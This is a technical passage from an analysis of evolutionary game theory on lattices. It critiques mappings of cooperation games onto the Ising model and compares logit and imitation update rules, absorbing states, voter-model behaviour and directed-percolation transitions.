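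But the mapping halves the field, because it keeps the value for one link although each player on a chain has two.

With payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, this changes what a player on the chain gains by cooperating:

| Cooperating neighbours | Summed payoffs | Averaged payoffs | Nash equilibrium mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 1 | −3 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| 2 | −4 | −2 | −2.5 |

The last column matches neither way of counting the payoffs, but it does match the summed payoffs of a game with fear 0.25 and greed 1.25 instead of 1 and 2. In general, the mapping replaces fear F with (3F − G)/4 and greed G with (3G − F)/4. If greed is more than three times fear, the new fear is negative and the mapping turns a Prisoner's Dilemma into a snowdrift game. This is why Sarkar and Benjamin's parameters produce a chain of alternating cooperators and defectors when P is 0.5. If fear is more than three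 times greed, the result is a stag hunt.

The effect on cooperation is large unless the noise is high:

| K | Chain with summed payoffs | Nash equilibrium mapping |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.03% | 9.8% |
| 0.5 | 1.7% | 19.2% |
| 1 | 10.5% | 27.7% |
| 2 | 23.0% | 35.7% |
| 4 | 34.0% | 41.8% |

When J is zero, as in the donation game and the two-player public goods game, halving the field has the same effect as doubling K. The mapping is then correct for players who average their payoffs. When J is not zero, changing K cannot correct the mapping, because the field is too weak relative to the coupling.

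### What the simulations sample

Benjamin and Tah compared three analytical methods with simulations of 1,000 players on a ring. The methods were Nash equilibrium mapping and Adami and Hintze's two calculations, which Benjamin and Tah renamed "aggregate selection" (the summed payoffs) and "Darwinian selection" (the single-player remedy). Each simulation ran for a million updates, or about a thousand per player. The games were hawk-dove and the two-player public goods game, with an optional fine p for free riders. They left the Prisoner's Dilemma to future work, but when free riding is the better choice, their public goods game is a donation game, which is a Prisoner's Dilemma with no coupling.

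They compared the response of m to a change in payoffs, the correlation between players at different distances, and "payoff capacity", the game's version of specific heat. In the public goods game, Nash equilibrium mapping matched the simulations on all three. Aggregate selection failed on all three, and Darwinian selection failed on payoff capacity at high noise. In the hawk-dove game, the mapping agreed well with the simulations, but Darwinian selection did not. Aggregate selection has no closed formula for that game. An earlier comparison, *Nash equilibrium mapping vs. Hamiltonian dynamics vs. Darwinian evolution* (2023), reported similar agreement for m and the average payoff in the same two games.

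The agreement looks like strong support for the mapping until one reads how the simulated players decide. In Benjamin and Tah's description, the program picks a player, looks up the strategy of "the nearest neighbour", and calculates her payoff against that neighbour with each of her two strategies. She therefore has one opponent at a time. (The description also has her switch whenever the Fermi function exceeds 0.5, which would remove the noise altogether. Since the results vary smoothly with K, the program presumably uses the function as a probability.)

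In the public goods game, the simulation and the mapping's formula must agree because both count only one of a player's two opponents. With c = 6, g = 1 and p = 1, a player loses 1 by providing against one opponent, so at K = 1 both give a 26.9 per cent chance that she provides. Against two opponents she would lose 2 and provide 11.9 per cent of the time. The agreement therefore does not show that leaving out the second opponent is correct.

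With a coupling, we can work out what such a simulation should find. A player who consults one neighbour with spin σ′ has an average spin of tanh((h₁ + Jσ′)/K). Since σ′ has only two values, this is a straight line in σ′, and its average over the population depends only on m. Setting that average equal to m gives

m = sinh(2h₁/K)/[cosh(2h₁/K) + exp(−2J/K)]

This is exactly the magnetisation of two players who face only each other, so the simulated ring has the same share of cooperators as a collection of isolated pairs. With payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 at K = 1, that share would be 23.4 per cent, compared with 27.7 per cent under the mapping and 10.5 per cent in a chain where each player has two opponents. Simulating this Prisoner's Dilemma would therefore have exposed the discrepancy.

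Hawk-dove is a much weaker test. Two hawks each lose d, a hawk takes v from a dove, and two doves get nothing. With d = 4, v = 1 and K = 1, the share of hawks is 46.5 per cent under the mapping, 43.4 per cent if players consult one neighbour, and 42.1 per cent if they add up payoffs from two. Benjamin and Tah emphasise that the mapping and the simulations have the same special point at v = d/2, but half the players are hawks there in all three versions, because the field is zero however many links one counts.

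For payoff capacity, they also replaced the simulated players' payoffs with the transformed ones, so that both methods would use the same numbers. This brings back the Pareto gap, because in the public goods game the transformed payoff for mutual free riding is positive whenever free riding is the better choice, even if the players actually receive nothing or pay a fine. They conclude that average payoff and payoff capacity are the best indicators of cooperation. These do separate the three methods most clearly. But payoff capacity in this game is h₁²/cosh²(h₁/K), which is the same for h₁ and −h₁, so it cannot distinguish a population of providers from one of free riders.

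Tah and Benjamin (2024), in *Selection pressure/Noise driven cooperative behaviour in the thermodynamic limit of repeated games*, applied the mapping to repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, in which players choose between strategies such as tit-for-tat and always defecting. They dropped the two rival methods as incorrect. The mapping matched their simulations exactly for three pairs of strategies and only fairly well for the other two. Such a gap could arise if the formula and the simulation count neighbours differently, but Tah and Benjamin do not test this.

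### Does cooperation emerge?

Sarkar and Benjamin conclude that cooperation "does emerge" in an infinite population even though each individual would do better by defecting. Benjamin and Sarkar also stress that a minority of providers survives when free riding is the equilibrium, and that this minority grows with the reward.

The minority exists at any positive noise K, but it consists of players making mistakes, and with the correct field it disappears as K approaches zero. A higher reward reduces the payoff lost through these mistakes, which makes them more common.

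Some of the more surprising findings in this line of work also depend on the halved field. Benjamin and Dash report that raising the temptation T can increase cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Under their formula, with R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and K = 1, raising T from 5 to 6 increases the share of cooperators from 27.7 to 30.2 per cent. With the field doubled, the share falls from 10.5 to 10.0 per cent, and raising T reduces cooperation on the chain at every noise level. They also report that raising the reward R increases cooperation, but the two effects cannot occur at the same payoffs, because R and T enter the formula only through T − R.

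A separate problem is that Benjamin and Tah's equations contradict their claim that a more valuable resource leads more hawk-dove players to choose dove. In those equations +1 stands for hawk and the field increases with the resource's value, v, so more players choose hawk as v rises. Sarkar and Benjamin had found this for the equivalent game of chicken, and Benjamin and Dash for hawk-dove itself.

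The claim of emergence also rests on an uneven comparison between two players who never make mistakes and an infinite population of players who do. When the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0 and the noise is K = 1, two players each cooperate 23.4 per cent of the time. Cooperation falls slightly, to 23.0 per cent, on an infinite chain where players average their payoffs over two neighbours, which keeps the stakes the same.

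## Why imitation with the same Fermi formula does not give an Ising model

Under the imitation rule, chance picks a player x and one of her neighbours, y. She copies y's strategy with probability

1/(1 + exp((payoff of x − payoff of y)/K))

and otherwise keeps her own. Szabó and Tőke used this rule on the square lattice in 1998. (Their players also play against themselves, which adds R to each cooperator's payoff and P to each defector's. The examples below leave this out.) Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, applied it to population genetics, where any individual can meet any other and the fitter type tends to replace the less fit. They named the process "pairwise comparison" and described K as a temperature of selection.

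Imitation uses the same formula as the logit rule but puts a different payoff difference into it. A logit player compares her payoff with what she would earn against the same neighbours if she switched strategy, while an imitating player compares her payoff with what another player earns against a different set of neighbours. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (Foster, Knight and Krapohl, 2026) calls copying rules "extrinsic" and rules based on a player's own options "intrinsic".

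### Two players on a boundary

Suppose that a straight boundary divides a square lattice into cooperators on the left and defectors on the right, with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. A cooperator on the boundary has three cooperating neighbours and earns 9. The defector facing her has one cooperating neighbour and earns 5 + 3 = 8. At K = 1, the two rules give these probabilities of switching:

| Player | Logit rule | Probability | Imitation rule | Probability |
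|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defector | earns 8, would earn 3 by cooperating | 0.7% | earns 8, neighbour earns 9 | 73.1% |
| Cooperator | earns 9, would earn 16 by defecting | 99.9% | earns 9, neighbour earns 8 | 26.9% |

The imitation figures apply once a player has picked the neighbour across the boundary, which happens a quarter of the time. Logit players on this boundary nearly all end up defecting, while copying favours cooperation. But a defector who copies her cooperating neighbour will earn 3, not the neighbour's 9, because only one of her own neighbours cooperates.

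*From Local Payoffs to Global Instabilities* (2026) describes the same comparison for players who always copy their best-scoring neighbour, where the outcome at a boundary depends on two players' payoffs, each calculated from that player's own number of cooperating neighbours.

We can write the comparison in Ising terms. Let s be the sum of the spins around the cooperator and s′ the sum around the defector. The cooperator then earns more than the defector by

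2h + J(s + s′) + q(s − s′)

where q = (R + T − S − P)/4 is the coefficient of the other player's choice, which the Ising energy leaves out. On the boundary s is 2, s′ is −2 and q is 1.75, so the difference is −6 + 0 + 7 = 1. If both players had equally cooperative neighbours, the last term would vanish and the rest would equal the logit player's Δ. But copying produces clusters, so cooperators tend to have more cooperating neighbours than defectors do, and q then works in their favour.

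Copying also extends the range of the interaction. A logit player's choice depends on her four neighbours, but an imitating player's choice also depends on her neighbours' neighbours, because they affect the payoffs she sees. This brings the total to twelve other players.

### Holding the cost fixed and varying the benefit

The donation game isolates the effect of q. Its Ising parameters, J = 0 and h = −zc/2, depend only on the cost c, while q = b/2 depends only on the benefit b. If a cooperator has n cooperating neighbours and a neighbouring defector has n′, the cooperator earns b(n − n′) − zc more. On the straight boundary this is 2b − 4c. With c = 1 and K = 1, a defector on the boundary turns to cooperation with these probabilities:

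| Benefit b | Cooperator's lead | Imitation rule | Logit rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −1 | 26.9% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 0 | 50.0% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 2 | 88.1% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 6 | 99.8% | 1.8% |

The imitation column again assumes that she has picked the cooperator. Every row has the same Ising energy, so no function of J, h and K can predict what imitating players do.

This also happens outside the donation game. Payoffs of T = 2, R = 0, P = 1 and S = 0 give the same J and h as T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. With the first set, the cooperator on the boundary earns 0 and the defector earns 5, so copying favours defection instead of cooperation.

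### Two states that players cannot leave

A lone cooperator among defectors earns nothing, while each of her neighbours earns 8. When she revises her strategy at K = 1, she almost certainly becomes a defector. On an all-defector lattice, no player can become a cooperator, because there is no cooperator to copy.

Detailed balance requires the two moves to occur equally often in the long run, so the configuration with the lone cooperator would need a probability of zero. But the Boltzmann distribution gives every configuration a positive probability at any temperature above zero. Changing J and h or adding longer-range interactions to the energy therefore cannot remove the contradiction. *Equilibrium behavior in a nonequilibrium system* (Lipowski and Lipowska, 2021) makes this argument for agents who copy a random neighbour without looking at payoffs.

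Universal cooperation is absorbing for the same reason. Szabó and Borsos note that every imitation rule has absorbing states, because copying cannot bring back a strategy that has died out. On a finite lattice with K above zero, some sequence of copies leads from any mixed configuration to a uniform one, so all players eventually use the same strategy. The long-run distribution therefore contains only the two uniform configurations, with probabilities that depend on the initial configuration. Under the logit rule, the long-run distribution does not depend on the initial configuration.

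On a large lattice, players can take so long to all adopt the same strategy that a simulation never reaches that state. The mixtures of cooperators and defectors that researchers report for such lattices are long-lived, but they are not Boltzmann equilibria.

### Very high noise

If a neighbour earns d more than the player who is revising, and K is large, the probability of copying is approximately

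1/2 + d/(4K)

*Approximate master equations for the spatial public goods game* (2026) uses this expansion to separate payoff-blind copying from a small correction for payoffs. With d = 1 and K = 10, the probability of copying is 52.5 per cent. As K grows to infinity, the correction disappears and the player copies the neighbour she has picked with probability one half. Apart from its speed, this is the voter model, in which people adopt the opinion of a random neighbour.

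A cooperator and a defector who are neighbours are now equally likely to convert each other. The share of cooperators, averaged over runs, therefore stays constant, which *q-deformed evolutionary dynamics in simple matrix games* (2024) also derives for networks. In any single run, the share fluctuates until all players use the same strategy. If 30 players on a 10 × 10 lattice cooperate at the start, 30 per cent of runs end in universal cooperation and 70 per cent in universal defection. Logit players at the same noise choose either strategy with equal probability, independently of each other, so about 50 of them cooperate at any moment, however many cooperated at the start.

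Godrèche and Picco (2024), in *Interfaces of the two-dimensional voter model in the context of SLE*, show that no single Ising temperature fits the voter model on the square lattice. A player at the boundary between groups who disagrees with one neighbour in four switches with probability 1/4. A zero-field Ising magnet matches this at a temperature of 3.64J, well above its critical temperature of 2.269J. But a player inside a group, who agrees with all four neighbours, never switches, which requires a temperature of zero.

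The exception is a chain, where infinitely noisy imitation corresponds to an Ising magnet at zero temperature. If a player's two neighbours agree, she can only follow them, and if they disagree, she switches half the time. An Ising spin at zero temperature behaves the same way in both cases. *Schrödinger-invariance in the voter model* (2025) accordingly identifies one dimension as the only case in which the voter model satisfies detailed balance.

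### Well-mixed populations

In a large population where everybody can meet everybody, cooperators and defectors face the same mix of opponents. The term with q therefore vanishes, and the difference between their payoffs is Δ, as in the logit rule. This makes the effect of copying easier to see.

Let x be the fraction of cooperators. A revising defector picks a cooperator with probability proportional to x(1 − x), and a revising cooperator picks a defector equally often. The probabilities of copying in the two directions are 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/K)) and 1/(1 + exp(Δ/K)). Subtracting the second from the first gives

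dx/dt = x(1 − x) tanh(Δ/2K)

where one unit of time gives each player one chance to revise on average. Traulsen and colleagues derived this equation for large populations, and at high K it reduces to the replicator equation, the standard model of natural selection between strategies.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, Δ is always negative, so x falls to zero at every noise level. K affects only how long this takes. The table uses a donation game with c = 1 and four randomly chosen opponents, which gives Δ = −4.

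| K | Logit rule: cooperators in the long run | Imitation rule: cooperators in the long run | Imitation rule: time from 50% to 1% cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 0% | 5 rounds |
| 4 | 26.9% | 0% | 10 rounds |
| 40 | 47.5% | 0% | 92 rounds |

Under imitation in a snowdrift game, the share of cooperators x settles where Δ is zero. With payoffs of T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 2, that share is one third at any K. Under the logit rule, it moves towards one half as K rises.

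A finite population also fluctuates at random. A higher K weakens the effect of the payoffs but does not change the size of these fluctuations, whereas a higher temperature would. *Directed percolation in higher-order social dilemmas* (2026) shows that the variance the fluctuations add per unit of time is x(1 − x) divided by the population size. K cancels because the copying probabilities in the two directions always add up to 1.

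In a small population, noise can affect whether everyone ends up cooperating or defecting. Traulsen and colleagues considered 20 players with T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1, each playing all the others, so that a defector always earns 21 more than a cooperator. If half the players cooperate at the start, their exact formula gives universal cooperation a probability of 10.9 per cent at K = 100, but less than one in a billion at K = 10. As K grows without bound, the probability approaches one half. Under the logit rule, noise instead sets the proportions of a lasting mixture of cooperators and defectors.

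In small groups, the two rules can even favour opposite strategies. Take a public goods game in which four players share six times the total contribution equally. A player who contributes 1 gets 1.5 back, a net gain of 0.5, so a logit player at K = 1 contributes 62.2 per cent of the time. But a defector receives the same share without contributing and always earns 1 more than a cooperator, so imitating players tend to defect. The multiplier does not affect their choice, because the common share cancels when they compare payoffs.

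Foster and colleagues consider well-mixed populations in which players occasionally change strategy at random, without favouring either strategy. They prove that if every defector earns more than every cooperator, copying cannot keep the average share of cooperators above one half. The proof does not cover the lattice boundary described above, where the cooperator earns more than the defector.

### Adding random strategy changes

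Random strategy changes remove the absorbing states. If a revising player occasionally ignores everyone else and picks a strategy by tossing a coin, the players can get from any configuration to any other, and the long-run distribution is unique. But it is still not a Boltzmann distribution on the square lattice, because detailed balance also fails around loops of ordinary moves.

Hase, Salinas and colleagues, in *The fluctuation-dissipation theorem and the linear Glauber model*, demonstrate this with the voter model plus noise. In game terms, let nine revisions in ten copy a random neighbour outright and let one in ten be a coin toss. Two neighbours, Ann and Beth, both cooperate. Ann's other three neighbours are two cooperators and a defector, while Beth's all cooperate. Ann and Beth each defect once and then return to cooperation, in one of two orders:

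| Move | Ann first | Probability | Beth first | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann defects | 0.275 | Beth defects | 0.05 |
| 2 | Beth defects | 0.275 | Ann defects | 0.5 |
| 3 | Ann returns | 0.5 | Beth returns | 0.725 |
| 4 | Beth returns | 0.95 | Ann returns | 0.725 |
| All four | | 0.036 | | 0.013 |

The second sequence is the first one run backwards. Under detailed balance the two products would be equal, but here the first is 2.7 times the second. No energy function can produce this, however many interactions it includes. The example ignores payoffs, so it represents imitation at very high K. The probabilities change smoothly with 1/K, so the two products still differ when K is large but finite.

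The noise also acts differently from a temperature. Hase and colleagues note that the noisy voter model has only one phase. A sufficiently large square lattice has no lasting majority, however rare the coin tosses are, whereas an Ising magnet without a field keeps a majority below its critical temperature.

Random changes restore an Ising model in one special case, payoff-blind copying on a chain. *The noisy voter model with general initial conditions* (2025) shows that the probability of a coin toss equals 1 − tanh(2J/temperature), so a probability of 0.1 corresponds to a temperature of 1.36J. This temperature comes entirely from the coin tosses, since K is infinite. *Coarsening and persistence in the voter model* stresses that the equivalence holds only in one dimension.

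In a well-mixed population, random strategy changes restore detailed balance but not the Ising energy of the payoffs. Switching probabilities depend only on the number of cooperators, so the order in which two players switch makes no difference, and the product of the transition probabilities around any loop is the same in both directions. Suppose the game is a donation game with Δ = −4 and K = 1, and a coin toss decides one revision in a hundred. The logarithm of the ratio of a defector's chance of switching to a cooperator's is −3.6 when half the population cooperates, but −5.2 when 1 per cent does. Under the logit rule it is −4 in both cases because J is zero, whereas copying makes a player's chance of switching depend on the other players' strategies even when the player's incentives do not.

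### What survives without an energy

*Universality of weak selection* (2010) states that imitation with the Fermi function "can be mapped onto the Ising model" if an individual's energy is the exponential of her payoff. This is true of the formula for a single comparison, which compares two exponentials. But it does not define an energy for the whole population, and the absorbing states rule out a Boltzmann distribution.

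The Metropolis and logit rules share an equilibrium because they share an energy, but imitation rules are not guaranteed to have the same equilibrium. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009) review the field in *Evolutionary game theory* and conclude that the details of the dynamics and interactions can change the outcome qualitatively. They say this runs against the intuition of physicists, who are used to ignoring such details.

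Some averages can still agree with the Ising model when detailed balance fails. Lipowski and Lipowska mixed agents who follow Glauber's rule with agents who copy at random, in a population where everyone interacts with everyone else. At nine tenths of the critical temperature, the magnetisation was 0.525 whether all the agents followed Glauber's rule or only half did, but the size of the fluctuations depended on the proportion of copiers. Matching the share of cooperators would therefore not be enough to show that a population behaves like an Ising magnet.

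Players who imitate still have two states, local interactions and a noise parameter, and large lattices of them can have phase transitions. Szabó and Tőke found thresholds in the temptation to defect at which one of the two strategies dies out. Without an energy, they could not calculate these thresholds from a Boltzmann distribution, so they tracked how copying changed the probabilities of all the patterns on clusters of up to six players. This worked well where both strategies were common but became unreliable near the thresholds, where distant players' choices are correlated.

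## How noise changes cooperation under imitation

When players copy their neighbours, cooperators can survive on a lattice only in clusters, because a cooperator needs several cooperating neighbours to earn more than the defectors next to her. A cooperator on a chain never has enough cooperating neighbours to do so. Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki pointed out in *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices* (2005) that in the weak Prisoner's Dilemma (R = 1, T = b, S = P = 0), a cooperator next to a defector on a chain earns at most 1, while the defector earns at least b. Cooperators therefore die out whenever b is above 1.

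### Clusters and their boundaries

On the square lattice, a cooperator on a straight boundary has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3, while the defector facing her earns b. The boundary therefore tends to move into the defectors' territory, but it does not stay straight because players revise one at a time in random order. Some defectors switch before others, and those who have not yet switched gain more cooperating neighbours to exploit.

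The table shows one defector at b = 1.05 as the players on either side of her start cooperating. The cooperator behind her earns 3 throughout. Each percentage is the chance that the defector, having picked this cooperator, copies her.

| Cooperators beside her | Her payoff | K = 0.01 | K = 0.3 | K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.05 | 100% | 99.8% | 54.9% |
| One | 2.10 | 100% | 95.3% | 52.2% |
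| Both | 3.15 | 0.00003% | 37.8% | 49.6% |

In the last row, the defector sits in a notch and earns more than any of the cooperators around her. At very low noise, she almost never switches to cooperation, and the cooperators copy her instead. At K = 0.3, cooperators still advance reliably along straight stretches of the boundary, where the payoff gap is large. The gap in the notch is only 0.15, which has little effect at this noise level, so the defector there often switches to cooperation. At K = 10, payoffs have little effect anywhere.

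*Effects of strategy-migration direction and noise in the evolutionary spatial prisoner's dilemma* (Wu and Holme, 2009) gives a similar explanation for why moderate noise is best for cooperators. In its simulations on a 200 × 200 square lattice, with b = 1.02 and 1.045, the share of cooperators peaked near K = 0.3.

Straight boundaries survive if all players revise at once and each copies her best-scoring neighbour, as in Nowak and May's original model. When each player plays against eight neighbours and herself, cooperators in that model can advance along straight lines up to b = 2. Szabó and Tőke found that the limit for cooperators fell below b = 1.4 in the noisy version at all three noise levels they tried.

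### Two thresholds in the temptation to defect

Szabó and Tőke's main simulations used square lattices of 200 × 200 to 1,000 × 1,000 players and started from random strategies. Each player played the weak Prisoner's Dilemma against her four neighbours and herself, so a cooperator among cooperators earned 5 and a defector among cooperators earned 4b. When b was below a first threshold, only slightly above 1, the defectors eventually died out. Between this threshold and a second, higher one, both strategies coexisted in proportions that did not depend on the starting configuration. Above the second threshold, the cooperators died out.

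At K = 0.1, cooperators made up 51.5 per cent of the players at b = 1.4 and disappeared at b = 1.8472. At K = 0.5, cooperators and defectors coexisted from b = 1.2687 to b = 1.6644.

Self-play raises these values a lot, because it gives a cooperator an extra 1 in every comparison with a defector. Szolnoki, Vukov and Szabó (2009), in *Selection of noise level in strategy adoption for spatial social dilemmas*, left it out and found that cooperators and defectors coexist on the square lattice at some noise level only if b is between 0.940 and 1.078. Without self-play, cooperators therefore survive on the square lattice only if the temptation is less than about 8 per cent above the reward.

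### Directed percolation

Close to the upper threshold, the last cooperators form scattered colonies that move, grow, split, merge and vanish. Close to the lower threshold, small groups of defectors do the same among cooperators. Szabó and Tőke explain how such a group moves. A lone defector earns 4b, the highest payoff in its neighbourhood, so a neighbour soon copies it. The two defectors then earn 3b each, while the cooperators beside them earn 4. If b is below 4/3, one of the two soon becomes a cooperator, and the remaining defector may be one site away from where the group began. Occasionally a player copies a less successful neighbour, which can split a group or eliminate it.

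The standard model of such processes is directed percolation, named after water seeping down through porous rock. Each wet pore may wet the pores beneath it, and depth corresponds to time. If too few pores connect, the water stops at some depth and cannot reappear further down. Hans-Karl Janssen and Peter Grassberger conjectured in the early 1980s that transitions into a single absorbing state generally follow the same laws as directed percolation near their thresholds, unless the system has a special symmetry. The game has two absorbing states, but a range where both strategies coexist separates them, so only one matters at each threshold.

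Transitions that follow the same laws form a universality class, and their critical exponents identify it. Near the upper threshold b₂, the share of cooperators should shrink as (b₂ − b)^β, where β is about 0.58 for directed percolation in two dimensions. Szabó and Tőke measured 0.56 ± 0.03 at K = 0.1 and 0.59 ± 0.03 at K = 0.5. For the share of defectors near the lower threshold, they measured 0.62 ± 0.05 at K = 0.5. (At K = 0.1 they saw no clear power law there, which they attribute to the strongly non-linear effect of b on the gangs' movement at low noise.)

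In the square-lattice Ising model, the magnetisation vanishes with an exponent of only 1/8. When the distance to the threshold shrinks tenfold, the share of cooperators falls by a factor of 3.8, while the Ising magnetisation falls by a factor of 1.3.

*Directed percolation in higher-order social dilemmas* provides a more precise test. Its simulations start from a single cooperator among defectors on a triangular lattice of up to 4,096 × 4,096 players, with the payoffs set at the threshold. Three quantities then change as powers of time:

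| Quantity | Measured exponent | Directed percolation |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that any cooperators remain | −0.44 | −0.4505 |
| Average number of cooperators | 0.22 | 0.2295 |
| Mean squared radius of surviving clusters | 1.135 | 1.1325 |

The threshold was S = 0.0375, which makes the game a snowdrift game. At the temptation and noise level used in these simulations, cooperators would therefore die out in every Prisoner's Dilemma on this lattice.

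The paper also derives an equation for the share ρ of cooperators in a small region when cooperators are rare:

∂ρ/∂t = gρ − uρ² + D∇²ρ + σ√ρ × random noise

The first two terms describe growth and its limits, and the third describes spreading to neighbouring regions. Near S = 0, g is proportional to S and u to T − 1, although correlations between neighbours shift both values on a lattice. The last term contains √ρ, so fluctuations vanish wherever there are no cooperators and cannot restart cooperation there. The Ising class does not fit, because thermal noise in an Ising magnet acts in every region whatever its state. The voter model's class does not fit either, because the payoffs break the symmetry it requires between the two strategies.

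### Three lattices with four neighbours each

In 2005, Szabó and colleagues measured how noise shifts the upper threshold on three lattices in which every player has four neighbours. They left out self-play and let S approach zero from below. The square lattice has no triangles. The kagome lattice consists of triangles that share corners, so one can cross the whole lattice by stepping from triangle to triangle. In the third lattice, players form fully linked groups of four, and each player also has one link to a player in another group.

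The clustering coefficient in the table is the share of pairs of a player's neighbours who are also neighbours of each other.

| Lattice | Clustering coefficient | Threshold b as K approaches 0 | Threshold as K rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0 | 1 | peaks near K = 0.32, then falls towards 1 |
| Groups of four | 1/2 | 1 | almost the same as on the square lattice |
| Kagome | 1/3 | 3/2 | falls steadily towards 1 |

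On the square lattice with b = 1.05, raising the noise from zero therefore produces two transitions. Cooperators first become able to survive, then die out again at higher noise. Both transitions belong to the directed percolation class.

The groups of four have the highest clustering coefficient but lose their cooperators at low noise, so clustering alone does not explain the table. Szabó and colleagues conjecture that cooperation survives at low noise if overlapping triangles span the whole lattice. Their preliminary simulations on the triangular lattice and the square lattice with eight neighbours agreed with this, while cooperators died out at low noise on the honeycomb and cubic lattices, which have no triangles. They also list the body-centred cubic lattice among those that keep cooperation, but with eight nearest neighbours per site that lattice has no triangles, so either the listing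 is a mistake or the lattice is a counterexample.

Vukov, Szabó and Szolnoki, in *Cooperation in noisy case*, explain how triangles help cooperation spread. Suppose the three players in one triangle cooperate and everyone else defects. Each cooperator earns 2 and also belongs to a second triangle, whose other two members are defectors who earn b each. One of these defectors soon copies her. The new cooperator earns only 1 and could easily switch back, but while she cooperates, the original cooperator earns 3. The remaining defector now has two cooperating neighbours and earns 2b. If b is below 3/2, that is less than 3, so she too tends to copy the original cooperator. The second triangle is then complete, and its members can convert others in the same way.

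This growth stops where two branches meet, because a defector between them can exploit cooperators on both sides. Branches meet often on lattices, which have many loops. Vukov and colleagues therefore also simulated triangles joined at random, which form few other loops. Of the four-neighbour networks they compared, this network sustained cooperation at the highest temptations when K was below about 0.4. At higher noise, a random network without triangles, which peaked near K = 0.37, did better. Avoiding longer loops helps at every noise level, and the triangles matter most at low noise.

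Cooperators survive on the kagome lattice at zero noise. But for b between 1 and about 1.18, Szolnoki and colleagues found that the share of cooperators has one peak near K = 0 and a higher one at moderate noise.

Playing in groups can have a similar effect to adding triangles. *Topology independent impact of noise on cooperation in spatial public goods games* (2009) points out that members of the same group affect one another's payoffs even if they are not neighbours, which creates effective triangles on square and honeycomb lattices.

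### Frozen clusters without noise

In Szabó and Tőke's simulations at K = 0.1, the share of cooperators fell in steps as b rose, and the steps became sharper at lower noise. They occurred at values of b such as 4/3 and 3/2, where two possible payoffs switch rank.

In *Topological traps in evolutionary games*, Segovia-Martin (2026) identified the clusters that sustain cooperation without noise. Each of the 10,000 players had eight neighbours, and all players copied their best-scoring neighbour at the same time. On the lattice, only solid rectangles of at least 3 × 3 cooperators survived once b passed 5/3. In a 3 × 3 block, the central player earns 8, a player in the middle of a side earns 5 and a corner player earns 3. The best-placed defector touches three cooperators and earns 3b. The block therefore grows while 3b is below 5 and keeps its size until 3b reaches 8. On a random network, the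 survivors were mostly stars, each a cooperator with eight cooperating neighbours.

The share of cooperators on the lattice fell from 43 per cent at b = 1.60 to 21 per cent at 1.65 and 0.02 per cent at 1.67. Segovia-Martin calls this collapse kinetic rather than critical, and argues that it happens because less robust clusters break down, not because blocks lose the ability to grow. The fall to 21 per cent supports this view, since blocks can still grow at b = 1.65. But the rest of the fall coincides with b = 5/3, where blocks stop growing.

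These blocks depend on the rule that each player copies her highest-earning neighbour. A corner player keeps cooperating because she touches the central player, who earns 8. Under the Fermi rule, she would often pick one of her five defecting neighbours instead, four of whom earn more than she does when b is above 3/2.

### When players also copy each other's noise

Szolnoki and colleagues also let players differ in K and copy it from one another. Each player decided separately whether to copy a neighbour's strategy and whether to copy that neighbour's K, using the Fermi formula with the player's own current K for both decisions. On a 1,000 × 1,000 square lattice with b = 1.05 and five initial values of K, one of these values took over after about 1,000 rounds. That value was slightly below the K that produces the most cooperation when all players share the same K. Bodies in thermal contact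 would instead settle at a temperature between their initial ones.

K is selected only while both strategies are present. Once everyone cooperates or everyone defects, all players earn the same, and values of K spread at random, as opinions do in the voter model. This happened in one run after 2,600 rounds, when cooperators died out because every initial K was too unfavourable for them. Rare random changes of strategy can keep the selection going. At b = 1.1, which is too high for cooperators to survive by copying alone, selection favoured a K of about 0.25 when players had a 2 per cent chance of changing strategy at random.

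On the kagome lattice at b = 1.1, populations that start with noise K below 0.038 move towards zero noise, and those that start with higher K move towards K = 0.212. When the starting values cover both ranges, the population ends up at K = 0.212.

When b is below 1, mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium, and the effect of noise reverses. For b between 0.940 and 1 on the square lattice, intermediate noise lets some defectors survive, while lower or higher noise leads to universal cooperation. Players whose noise level starts in this intermediate range settle at its low-noise edge, where everyone cooperates.

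### Very high noise

Biologists call high noise "weak selection" because payoffs then have little influence on who copies whom. Wang, Li and Szolnoki (2026), in *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity*, start from copying that ignores payoffs, where one randomly placed cooperator among N − 1 defectors takes over with probability 1/N. Selection is usually said to favour cooperation if payoffs raise this probability. On a 10 × 10 lattice, 1/N is 1 per cent, so a favoured strategy can still lose almost every time.

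Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Imitation dynamics on networks with incomplete information*, confirm that weak selection never favours cooperation under the imitation rule when all players have the same number of neighbours. For the donation game with benefit b and cost c, their formula gives a critical ratio b/c of 1 − N, which is negative, so no donation game can meet the condition.

*Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* (Wang, Perc and Szolnoki, 2024) helps explain why clusters do not help cooperators here. At weak selection, a strategy spreads if the players who use it earn more on average than their immediate neighbours. Cooperators pay a cost, so to earn more they need more cooperating neighbours than their own neighbours have, and blind copying does not provide them. After a player copies a random neighbour, she agrees with a second randomly picked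 neighbour as often as the two picks agree with each other. In a large population, players one link apart therefore end up agreeing as often as players two links apart. A cooperator then receives no more from the cooperators around her than her neighbours receive from those around them, so the cost leaves her earning less than they do on average.

The term q(s − s′) in the payoff comparison between a cooperator and a defector averages to zero along the ragged boundaries that blind copying produces. At moderate noise, payoffs also shape the clusters, and this term can outweigh the cost.

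The result changes if a player instead drops her own strategy and copies one of her neighbours, choosing each with a probability proportional to exp(payoff/K). She compares her neighbours' payoffs with one another and ignores her own. In a large population, weak selection favours cooperation under this rule once b/c exceeds the number of neighbours. For 100 players with four neighbours each, the exact threshold is 4.3.

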